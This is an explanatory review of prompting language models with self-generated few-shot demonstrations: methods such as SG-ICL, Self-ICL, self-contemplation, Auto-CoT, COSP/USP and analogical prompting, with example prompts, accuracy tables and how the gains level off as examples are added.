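# Self-generated few-shot examples for eliciting what a language model can do: how many help and where the gains stop

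## How examples in a prompt work, and what it means to do without labels

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and the text a user gives it is called the prompt. Besides the question, a prompt can include solved examples of the same kind of question, called demonstrations or shots, which often help the model answer better. People usually write the demonstrations or take them from a dataset in which each question has an accepted answer, called a gold label. Many tasks have no gold labels, but the model can answer the example questions itself, or even invent them. Researchers use these self-generated demonstrations to raise scores and to find out how much ability the model already had. Getting a model to show ability it already has, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation.

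Prompting with demonstrations became standard practice with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 its tasks purely as text, without updating its parameters. They called the setting zero-shot when the prompt held only an instruction, one-shot when it also held one demonstration, and few-shot when it held as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Few-shot now tends to mean a handful of demonstrations, and many-shot means roughly a hundred or more.

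### One task with zero, one and three examples

Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A zero-shot prompt could look like this:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: I checked my watch four times.
Sentiment:
```

The one-shot version puts a solved review in between:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: A warm, clever film.
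Sentiment: positive

Review: I checked my watch four times.
Sentiment:
```

And with three:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: A warm, clever film.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of shouting.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I would see it again tomorrow.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I checked my watch four times.
Sentiment:
```

The model continues the text after the last colon. In the zero-shot prompt, "negative" is a reasonable continuation, but so is "2/10", or a sentence about pacing. One demonstration mostly settles which kind of answer is wanted. Three also show that both labels occur and that a complaint need not contain a word like "bad". People have the same trouble with bare instructions. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres, which doesn't make clear what the table should contain. In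 many experiments, the experimenter takes the permitted label to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer.

For tasks that need several steps of reasoning, a demonstration can include those steps, known as a chain of thought, between the question and the answer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, that more demonstrations generally help, but that each one usually adds less than the one before.

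### Four things a demonstration can convey

A demonstration shows the format of the answer, such as one lower-case word after "Sentiment:". It also shows which task the user means, since a film review could instead be classified by genre. The pairing of a particular question with a particular answer is evidence about the rule connecting them. If the demonstration includes a chain of thought, it also shows a way to solve the problem.

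A correct demonstration does all of this at once, so we can't tell from a rise in accuracy which part caused it. The distinction matters a lot when labels are missing, because unlabelled reviews and the two label words are enough to convey the format and the task. Pairing each review with its correct label requires someone to know the answer. Showing a method of solution does too, though less strictly, because a sound method can still lead to a wrong answer.

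### The random-label experiment of 2022

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the pairing of inputs with correct labels matters, separately from the other features of demonstrations. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering. They ran each dataset in three conditions: no demonstrations, 16 demonstrations with gold labels, and the same 16 with every label replaced by a random draw from the permitted set. They counted twelve models by running six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, with two methods each. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

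Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In most cases, demonstrations with random labels still clearly beat having no demonstrations. When all the labels were wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain from correctly labeled demonstrations on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

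Other changes lowered scores more. When the team swapped the example texts for random sentences from a news corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the models in that test. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations that listed only texts or only labels, without the question–answer format, did about as badly as no demonstrations or worse. Scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were gold or random.

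Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned links such as the one between praise and the word "positive" in their original training, and that demonstrations mainly bring them out. This made label-free prompting look plausible. If random labels keep most of the benefit, a model's own answers should keep at least as much, because they should be right more often than chance.

### What later experiments changed

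Min and colleagues' result is an average, and later work only partly supports it. In their own tests, random labels lowered GPT-J's score on a dataset of financial news by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a hate speech dataset on which the same model did about 80 points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy in that study fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. Random labels also do less harm than entirely wrong ones, because with two options about half of them are correct by chance.

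The more important follow-up on how many examples help is *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes task recognition, where the model identifies a task it already knows, from task learning, where it picks up a new pairing from the prompt. Random labels allow only recognition. To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless numbers, letters or symbols and gave no description of the task. Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added. With meaningless but consistent labels, accuracy rose with both, and with 16 demonstrations the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their scores with correct labels. So the gain that doesn't depend on correct answers stops after a few examples, and any further gain has to come from correct pairings. In a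 prompt without labels, only the model's own answers can supply those pairings.

Small models now seem able to learn which label goes with which input from examples in a prompt, though Pan and colleagues thought they could not. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces the process inside three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. At the position of each label, middle layers store the class of the example just before it. Upper layers then match the class of the final question against the stored classes and copy out the corresponding label. Larger current models follow the pairings too. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the example texts fixed but swapped labels such as "protest" and "rally", and the predictions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B shifted toward the swapped labels. Other results still fit the older pattern, in which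 correct pairings matter little. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two models that take audio input kept to the right answer format just as well after the experimenters shuffled the labels.

Labels taken from a model's own answers can be less varied than random ones, which can sharply reduce accuracy. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then asked about items of the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. A model that leans toward "true" when it labels its own examples could produce such a prompt. One safeguard is to draw equal numbers of "true" and "false" answers, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues do in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*.

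### Sorting the label-free methods

The methods differ in what the experimenter already has and what the model must generate. If the experimenter has a pool of unlabelled questions, the model generates only the answers, which are called pseudo-labels when they are used in place of gold labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe a version called bootstrapping, in which the answers from one round of prompting become the demonstrations for the next.

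Without a pool of questions, the model has to write the questions as well. *Self-Generated In-Context Learning* (SG-ICL; Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives the model a label and has it write a text to fit. For example, the prompt shows the test review and asks for a negative one. *Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the test question and a task description. The model writes new questions, answers each in a separate prompt, and then receives the question-answer pairs ahead of the test question.

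| Given | Model supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of unlabelled questions | Answers | Bootstrapping in Canavan and colleagues |
| Pool of unlabelled questions | Reasoning and answers | Auto-CoT, a method from 2022 |
| Test question and label names | A question to fit each label | SG-ICL |
| Test question and task description | Questions and answers, with reasoning if wanted | Self-ICL |
| Label names only | A question to fit each label | A variant Kim and colleagues ran for comparison |

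Even the last row is not quite "nothing", since the label names carry a good deal of the task.

Methods further down the table rely more on the model already understanding the task. *Self-Evolving GPT* (2024) lists wrong formatting, noise and low diversity as common faults of demonstrations that a model writes from scratch. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (2025) found that SG-ICL and Self-ICL both did poorly with LLaMA2-7B, a small model, and attributes this to the model's inability to work out the task from its description. Chen and colleagues warn that models tend to copy the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the test question, and demonstrations written from the test question do resemble it. Min and colleagues found that models tolerate wrong labels, but they used texts drawn at random from real data, so their finding may not carry over to demonstrations written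 this way.

Some experiments have the model write solutions and then keep only those whose final answer matches the answer key. These demonstrations are self-generated but not label-free. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, checking against the key keeps 60 wrong answers out of the prompt. This step is impossible without labels, as *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) notes about its own filtered comparison, which it includes only for analysis. Labels can also enter less obviously. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Shrivastava and colleagues followed earlier work in requiring consistent answers, but the rule for what counts as consistent came from the gold labels. Demonstrations can still be label-free if gold labels are used only to grade the final test answers and nothing from the grading goes back into the prompt.

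### Gap recovered

Raw accuracy says little about how well a label-free method replaces labels, because tasks differ so much in how far demonstrations can help at all. The usual remedy is to place the method on a scale from zero-shot accuracy to accuracy with gold demonstrations:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{gold few-shot} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

Suppose a model scores 60% zero-shot, 80% with gold demonstrations and 75% with its own. The method closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the gap recovered is 75%.

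The formula has the same form as one Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. The floor in that setting is the weak model's score, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, so percentages from the two settings can't be compared. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* instead uses the share of the gap that random labels fail to close.

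The percentage of the gap recovered is unstable when the gap is small, so it needs to be reported with the zero-shot and gold-demonstration accuracies. On a task of telling male from female bloggers, Wen and colleagues had measured about 65% zero-shot and 80% with gold demonstrations, while Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, possibly because of a different prompt format. A method that scores 77% recovers 80% of the 15-point gap but 67% of the 3-point gap, where one point of noise in the score changes the result by 33 percentage points. The percentage recovered can also exceed 100%, or be negative when the demonstrations lower accuracy.

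### Base, instruction-trained and reasoning models

How much a model needs demonstrations depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions, so demonstrations are a natural way to show it the task and the format. Most of the random-label work used base models.

An instruction-trained model has had further training on instructions from many tasks, each paired with a good answer, so a plain request already gives it much of what a base model needs examples for. Prompts for such models usually use a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's, and the template can change the effect of demonstrations. When Liu gave two instruction-trained models the same-label demonstrations as raw text, their scores fell by 52 to 87 points. With the template, the drop shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,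 while the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were erratic.

A reasoning model has learned to work at length before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes). It writes a chain of thought without being shown one, so a worked example may teach it little about how to solve a problem.

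## A handful of examples prepared before the question is answered

The first label-free methods date from 2022 and 2023, when most models still gained a lot from a worked example. In each, the model prepares one to eight demonstrations, and the experimenter pastes them into a new prompt before the test question. Writing the examples and the answer in a single reply is a different procedure with different results, as is labelling hundreds of questions. The models were GPT-J, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM series. All are far behind current models, so the accuracies don't reflect current performance.

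### SG-ICL: the label first, then the text

Kim and colleagues tested SG-ICL on GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from the random-label experiments. Two of their four tasks were sentiment datasets, SST-2 with two classes and SST-5 with five. The other two, RTE and CB, require judging whether one sentence follows from another.

For film reviews, the experimenter asks the model to write a new review for each label in turn, until there are eight. For sentence pairs, the model keeps the first sentence of the test item and writes a new second sentence that fits the label. Because the label is chosen first, the model doesn't have to classify anything at this stage, and a demonstration is wrong only if the model fails to write text that fits its label. The experimenter then puts the eight labeled examples before the test item and takes the label with the highest probability.

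The self-generated examples beat zero-shot prompting on all four tasks. On SST-2 and SST-5, Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-J with one to eight gold demonstrations, and eight self-generated ones outperformed sets of up to five gold ones. They therefore estimate that a self-generated example is worth about 0.6 of a gold one (five divided by eight). That is an average over eight examples, on two sentiment tasks and one model, so we can't infer from it how much the first example adds or how much a ninth would add. Accuracy with randomly drawn gold demonstrations depended a good deal on the draw, and was steadier with the self-generated sets.

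### One question through Self-ICL's three stages

Self-ICL starts with less, because nobody supplies the labels. Suppose the test question asks for a film recommendation. In simplified wording, the first prompt is:

```
Task: Choose the film most similar to those in the list.

Example: Alien, Jaws, The Thing, Predator
Options: (A) Notting Hill (B) The Terminator (C) Babe (D) Amélie

Write three new, diverse and creative examples for this task.
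```

The model returns three questions with options but no answers. In the second stage each one goes into a prompt of its own, with no demonstrations:

```
Task: Choose the film most similar to those in the list.

Question: Toy Story, Shrek, Finding Nemo, Up
Options: (A) Heat (B) Psycho (C) Ratatouille (D) Fargo
Answer:
```

Suppose the model answers (C) here and answers the other two in the same way. These are the pseudo-labels. The third prompt puts everything together:

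```
Task: Choose the film most similar to those in the list.

Question: Toy Story, Shrek, Finding Nemo, Up
Options: (A) Heat (B) Psycho (C) Ratatouille (D) Fargo
Answer: (C)

(the other two invented questions, with the model's answers)

Question: Alien, Jaws, The Thing, Predator
Options: (A) Notting Hill (B) The Terminator (C) Babe (D) Amélie
Answer:
```

This takes five calls to the model per test question. In a version with reasoning, the second-stage prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", and the demonstration includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

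Chen and colleagues tested Self-ICL on text-davinci-003, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. They used 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models had scored below the average person. Average accuracy rose from 50.8% zero-shot to 53.9% with three self-generated examples. Three real examples gave 55.5%, so the self-generated ones achieved about two thirds of that gain. With reasoning, Self-ICL also reached 55.5%, which Chen and colleagues describe as on par with real demonstrations, but the real demonstrations included no reasoning, so the comparison favors Self-ICL.

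Three examples did better than one, and one did better than none. Three examples with random labels also beat none, but they did worse than a single example with the model's own answer. So part of the gain came from showing the format and the kind of question, as in the random-label experiment of 2022, and part came from the answers being right more often than chance. But all these differences fall within the 3.1 points between zero and three examples. Chen and colleagues also didn't test more than three, so their experiment can't show where the gain stops.

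Results varied widely across tasks. Self-ICL won on 18 and lost on 5. On a task about working out when a person was free during a day, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 35.6%. Three real examples also lowered it, to 39.2%, so the problem there seems to be demonstrations in general. On Ruin Names, where the model picks the funniest edit of a film or band name, accuracy was 54.4% zero-shot, 66.4% with self-generated examples and 84.0% with real ones. The model evidently couldn't generate whatever made the real examples more useful. Gains were also smaller on a PaLM 2 model (1.1 points) and a version of GPT-3.5 (1.2 points).

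### Self-contemplation: all the examples in one call

Self-contemplation prompting (SEC) produces the same kind of prompt more directly. In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) showed the model the test question and asked it to write four or five similar questions with answers. In a second call, they placed these examples before the test question. They compared the results with those from the same number of human-written examples on tasks including grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval). The mathematics scores below are for prompts with a chain of thought.

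| Model | Task | Zero-shot | Own examples | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 73.4% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | MATH | 31.7% | 33.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | 48.8% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 86.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | MATH | 32.6% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 34B | GSM8K | 34.5% | 45.6% | 44.5% |

The model's own examples did about as well as human ones nearly everywhere. This doesn't show that each model-written example is as good as a human-written one, because the human set was the same for every question in a dataset, while the model wrote a new set for each question. Li and colleagues credit this tailoring for the wins on MATH. Similar averages also hide differences on individual questions. On GSM8K, the model answered about 22% of the questions correctly with one kind of example and incorrectly with the other.

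SEC's accuracy often peaked at about two examples on GSM8K and HumanEval, fewer than with human-written examples. Li and colleagues argue that tailored examples are already relevant, so they need less variety. On HumanEval, accuracy fell slightly as the number of examples rose. They suspect that the model wrote overly simple programs as examples and then underestimated the real task, but the evidence is thin because the self-written solutions averaged about 7 lines, compared with 7.8 for the reference solutions.

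They also checked the examples behind 20 right and 20 wrong answers on GSM8K. All five examples were correct in 13 of the 20 cases where the final answer was right, but in only 2 of the 20 where it was wrong. Bad examples may have caused some of those failures. But when the model can't solve a question, it will also tend to write similar questions that it can't solve, and this check can't separate the two explanations. In three cases the final answer was right although all five examples were wrong. The errors in those examples were usually slips in arithmetic or formatting rather than bad reasoning.

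The method needs a fairly capable model. Among three versions of GPT-3.5, the weaker ones did worse with their own examples than with human ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models' trouble following the instructions and to the poor examples they generated.

### Copying from a close match

Self-ICL prompts the model for "diverse" questions because models tend to copy the label of a demonstration that closely matches the test question. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) named this the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. To measure it on a dataset of product reviews, they included the test item itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J repeated the label 90.8% of the time when it was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, copied more often, at 94.2% and 81.7%.

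Random labels do little harm when the demonstrations are chosen at random, but Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did much worse than correct ones when the demonstrations were those most similar to the test item.

Z-ICL takes sentences from a large text collection and gives them random labels. To keep the model from copying those labels, it uses the sentence next to the closest match to the test input, and it replaces the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". With 16 such examples, GPT-J averaged 65.8% on six datasets, against 61.0% with no demonstrations and 67.9% with gold ones. Without the two precautions, it averaged 58.5%, which is worse than with no demonstrations.

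When self-written examples became more similar to the test input, accuracy fell in one study and rose in another. Chen and colleagues removed the words "new", "diverse" and "creative" from the Self-ICL prompt, which made the invented questions more like the test question, and accuracy fell. In Kim and colleagues' study of SG-ICL, GPT-J wrote examples more similar to the test review when it was shown that review than when it was given only the label, and accuracy rose. The results likely differ because SG-ICL writes a similar text for every class, so copying doesn't favour any one label, and the labels are less likely to be wrong. In Self-ICL, a closely matching example may have a wrong answer with nothing to offset it.

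### Auto-CoT: real questions, chosen for variety

With a pool of real questions, accuracy depends on which ones the model answers to make the demonstrations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, tested this on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. For each question, they had GPT-3 solve the most similar other questions step by step and used the solutions as demonstrations. Accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 86.2% when the other questions were picked at random. Zero-shot reasoning got 78.7% and hand-written demonstrations got 91.7%, so the random picks closed 58% of that gap and the similar ones 32%.

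GPT-3 had got 128 questions wrong zero-shot. With similar demonstrations it still failed on 46.9% of them, and with random ones on 25.8%. One of these questions asked how long a chef would need to cook the *rest* of his potatoes. The similar demonstrations were also about chefs and potatoes, and in all of them GPT-3 had given the time for the whole batch, a mistake it then repeated. On two other datasets, where people had written the reasoning, the most similar questions made the best demonstrations, so the harm comes from wrong answers in the similar demonstrations.

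The resulting method, Auto-CoT, groups similar questions into clusters and takes one from each as a demonstration. It favors short questions with short solutions because long ones contain more mistakes. In MultiArith, GPT-3 had failed on 52.3% of the questions in one of eight clusters. Auto-CoT takes at most one question from that cluster, and Zhang and colleagues found that one or two wrong demonstrations out of eight did no harm. Across ten reasoning datasets, Auto-CoT matched or beat hand-written demonstrations.

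*Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that when examples are chosen for variety, some may have little to do with the test question. To address this, the paper has the model rewrite each solution in turn with the other solutions as demonstrations, which amounts to bootstrapping on a very small set.

Real questions gave little advantage over invented ones when Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-3.5. Auto-CoT, which uses real questions, scored 77.5% on GSM8K, and SEC, which invents its own, scored 77.0%. On school science questions, Auto-CoT scored 87.8% and SEC scored 86.9%.

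### COSP and USP: keeping the answers that look reliable

Auto-CoT chooses mainly by the question and makes little attempt to judge whether the answer is right. Two methods from Google do try to judge it, still without labels. The first is consistency-based self-adaptive prompting (COSP), which Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, designed for reasoning problems. The model solves each unlabelled question several times, with some randomness so that the solutions differ. COSP keeps only the solutions that reach the most common answer, then scores each question by how much the answers disagreed:

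$$H = -\frac{\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of solutions and $p_a$ is the share of them that ended in answer $a$. With seven solutions, $H$ is 0 if they all agree, about 0.41 if five agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, and 1 if all seven differ. On three arithmetic datasets, $H$ was clearly lower for the questions that PaLM-62B answered correctly.

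COSP then adds a smaller penalty for repetition within a solution. In one example, PaLM-62B was shown a correct solution that stated each step several times, and it kept writing that a boy had 11 dollars without finishing the sum. Another penalty keeps the chosen demonstrations from being too alike. The best-scoring demonstrations go into a second prompt, the model again answers several times, and the final answer is decided by majority vote over both rounds.

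In *Zero-shot adaptive prompting of large language models* (Wan and Sun, 2023), average accuracy on six reasoning tasks improved by 10–15% for PaLM-62B and GPT-3, and by just over 3% for the much larger PaLM-540B. The extra sampling doesn't explain the gains, because the baselines also took majority votes and used roughly the same amount of computation.

Majority voting makes no sense for a summary, since two good summaries will hardly ever be identical. In the follow-up, universal self-adaptive prompting (USP), the measure of confidence therefore depends on the task, as Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*:

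- For classification, a single query is enough. USP looks at the probabilities the model gives to the labels and prefers questions where they are concentrated on one. It also takes about equal numbers from each class, because a model can be more confident about some classes than others.
- For short answers, it measures agreement between samples, as COSP does.
- For long texts, it measures how much the wording of several samples overlaps. It throws out abnormally high scores, which often mean that the model has confidently continued the text instead of summarising it.

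The first demonstration is the one with the highest confidence $F$. Each later one is the candidate $p$ with the highest value of

$$F(p) - 0.2 \times \max_{s}\, \text{similarity}(p, s)$$

where $s$ runs over the demonstrations already chosen and both terms are first put on a common scale. The whole procedure needs only 64 unlabelled questions per task.

As a useful control, Wan and colleagues also drew the demonstrations at random from the same self-answered questions. The first two rows below are for PaLM-540B with five demonstrations, and the last is for a PaLM 2 model with three.

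| Tasks | Zero-shot | Own answers, random | Own answers, USP | Gold | Gap recovered, random | Gap recovered, USP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classification tasks | 68.2% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 84% | 110% |
| 5 short-answer tasks | 52.4% | 58.9% | 60.6% | 62.0% | 68% | 86% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 49.5% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 23% | 43% |

Most of the improvement came from simply having self-answered examples, and selecting them carefully added another 1.3 to 2.2 points. On the hardest tasks, even the selected examples closed less than half of the gap.

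The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the model had been least confident zero-shot, so a user without labels can use the model's confidence as a hint about whether the method is worth trying. But agreement and confidence are only proxies for correctness. If GPT-3 had made its potato mistake in all seven solutions, COSP would have given that question a perfect score for agreement.

### Two methods from 2026 that still need labels

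Two recent papers are relevant to these methods, though both need labels. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with demonstrations that the model wrote itself and whose answers match the answer key. The reasoning can still be bad, because the model may have guessed or remembered the answer and made up an explanation afterwards. So they test whether the same reasoning works on three similar training questions. The model turns its solution into a short program, changes only the inputs to fit each question, and runs it. They discard solutions that fail too often.

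With Llama 3 8B, this cut the share of mathematics training questions that yielded a demonstration from 86% to 52%. Accuracy on GSM8K went from 81.9% to 82.1%, which is within the variation between runs. On a harder variant with two extra clauses in each problem, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.1% to 65.3%.

The method uses gold labels to check both the original answer and the answers to the similar questions. In principle the model's own majority answers could replace them, but Ye and colleagues didn't try that. Their results are a reason to expect less from filters that look only at final answers, as the agreement scores in COSP and USP do, because self-generated examples with correct answers can still leave a model worse off than no examples. On a task about working out dates, Llama 3 8B got 70.8% with zero-shot reasoning and 53.6% with self-written demonstrations whose answers all matched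 the gold labels. The stricter test raised this only to 62.8%. Part of the loss is probably due to a mismatch between tasks, since the demonstrations came from a different dataset, of questions about written passages.

*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, May 2026) starts with a prompt that already contains demonstrations, so it is less closely related to self-generated examples than its title suggests. The method keeps the prompt's words but adjusts their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, until the model assigns higher probability to the demonstrated answers. On 12 tasks built around random strings, which a model can't have memorised, average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B.

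The method improves the model without outside feedback, but the demonstrated answers have to be correct, and Saglam and Kalogerias haven't validated it with fewer than three examples. With pseudo-labels, the same adjustment would presumably also make the model more confident in its own mistakes. Even with correct labels, confidence can rise much more than accuracy. On a true-or-false task about spotting duplicates, Qwen3-4B became much more confident about the demonstrated answers, but its accuracy on new questions rose only from 73% to 75%.

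## Examples written in the same reply as the answer

In all the methods described so far, the model finishes its examples first and the experimenter pastes them into a new prompt. This is called decoupled prompting. In integrated prompting, the model writes its examples and answers the test question in a single reply, which saves a call and needs no copying. It also puts the test question before the examples, so the model has already read the question when it starts writing them. Researchers disagree about whether the gain in accuracy comes from the finished examples or from the process of writing them.

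### Analogical prompting

People often approach a new problem by recalling a similar one. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, turned this habit into a prompt and called the method analogical prompting. In simplified wording, the prompt is:

```
Problem: A book costs $19.50 after a 25% discount. What was the original price?

Relevant problems: Recall three related problems that differ from each other.
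Describe each one and explain how to solve it.

Then solve the original problem.
```

The model writes three problems with worked solutions, then solves the original problem in the same reply. The prompt asks for problems that differ from each other because some models otherwise write nearly the same one several times. Without that request, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.9% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 37.3% to 35.2% on MATH (competition problems).

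Yasunaga and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for one to five examples. The top row gives its accuracy when told only to think step by step.

| Examples requested | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 33.9% |
| 1 | 76.1% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 37.1% |

The first three examples produced almost all of the gain. A single example helped little, which Yasunaga and colleagues attribute to the model relying too heavily on it. They recommend using three to five.

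They also compared the model's own examples on GSM8K with examples retrieved from the training set, using the five problems most similar to each test question and their correct solutions. They tested four versions of GPT-3 of increasing strength.

| Model | Step by step, no examples | Retrieved examples | Own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| text-davinci-001 | 6% | 11% | 9% |
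| text-davinci-002 | 22% | 47% | 48% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 57% | 61% |

The two weaker models did better with retrieved examples, and the strongest did better with its own. Yasunaga and colleagues argue that this is because a strong model has learned enough related problems to write useful examples, while a weak one often writes invalid ones. The text-davinci models had a little outside help, because their prompts included a demonstration of how to write examples.

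The model's examples were good only slightly more often when its answer was right than when it was wrong. Yasunaga and colleagues reviewed 50 correctly solved problems and found that the examples were relevant and correct in 35 and irrelevant or wrong in the other 15. Among 50 failures, the examples were relevant and correct in 28. In these failures, the test problem was often harder than the examples.

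### The same kind of example, written or pasted

If poor examples can precede right answers, perhaps the model benefits from writing an example even when the result is no use. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, set out to separate the two. In their zero-shot prompt, the model had to give the answer alone, with no working. Their integrated prompt, shortened here, added one step:

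```
Question: In how many ways can you put 5 different balls into 3 different boxes?

Step 1: Create one similar problem. Give only the problem and its final answer.
Step 2: Use it as a guide and answer the question. Give only the answer.
```

In the illustration they print, the model asks about 4 balls and 2 boxes, answers 16, and then gives the correct answer to the original question, 243. For decoupled prompting, the model creates the problem in one call, and a second prompt presents it as a finished example:

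```
Example question: In how many ways can you put 4 different balls into 2 different boxes?
Example answer: 16

Question: In how many ways can you put 5 different balls into 3 different boxes?
Answer:
```

Here are the results for GPT-4o and for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

| Model | Dataset | Zero-shot | Integrated | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 49.9% | 54.6% | 50.5% |
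| GPT-4o | MATH | 33.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GSM8K | 32.7% | 35.2% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 25.3% | 28.3% | 26.7% |

Integrated prompting scored highest for all five models that Gwak and colleagues tested, on both datasets, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. Individual differences are less certain, because each score on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The paper describes a MATH test of 5,000 problems, but many of the MATH percentages are not multiples of 0.02, as they would be with that many problems. The scores fit a test of about 487 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2 points.

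More examples helped only when the model wrote them in the same reply. These are Llama 3.3 70B's scores on GSM8K, where it got 32.7% with no example:

| Examples | Integrated | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 32.4% |

The two arrangements differ by 1.6 points with one example, which could be noise, and by 7 points with two, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. The integrated score had stopped rising by four examples, and the pasted examples never clearly beat having none.

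### Four controls

Gwak and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from creating a problem and that the finished problem adds little. They ran several controls to rule out other explanations.

Any text before the answer may help, because it gives the model more computation. One test of this replaced the new problem with 50 random letters. Llama 3.3 70B then scored 33.8% on GSM8K, compared with 32.7% for zero-shot and 35.2% for integrated prompting. This suggests that length alone doesn't account for the whole gain, but the remaining 1.4 points are close to the noise, and 50 letters is shorter than most word problems.

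*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) provides better evidence on GPT-4o. Greenblatt added meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, after competition problems that models had to answer immediately. GPT-4o did not improve (19.2% without the filler and 18.4% with it), so its 4.6-point gain on MATH from integrated prompting probably depends on what it writes. The same may not hold for newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% with filler, so repeating Gwak and colleagues' experiment on a model like that would require a filler control of matching length.

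The example may also help because it appears in the same reply as the answer. Gwak and colleagues tested this by giving the model a finished example to copy out before answering. On MATH, copying raised GPT-4o from 32.6% to 35.9%, compared with 37.9% for integrated prompting. It raised Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, from 36.3% to 37.8%, compared with 38.4%. Copying therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and integrated prompting for both models, even though they created nothing. The rest of the gap, which creating the example could explain, is about nine problems for GPT-4o and three for Gemini. Gwak and colleagues still call creation the principal factor, but this control suggests that it isn't.

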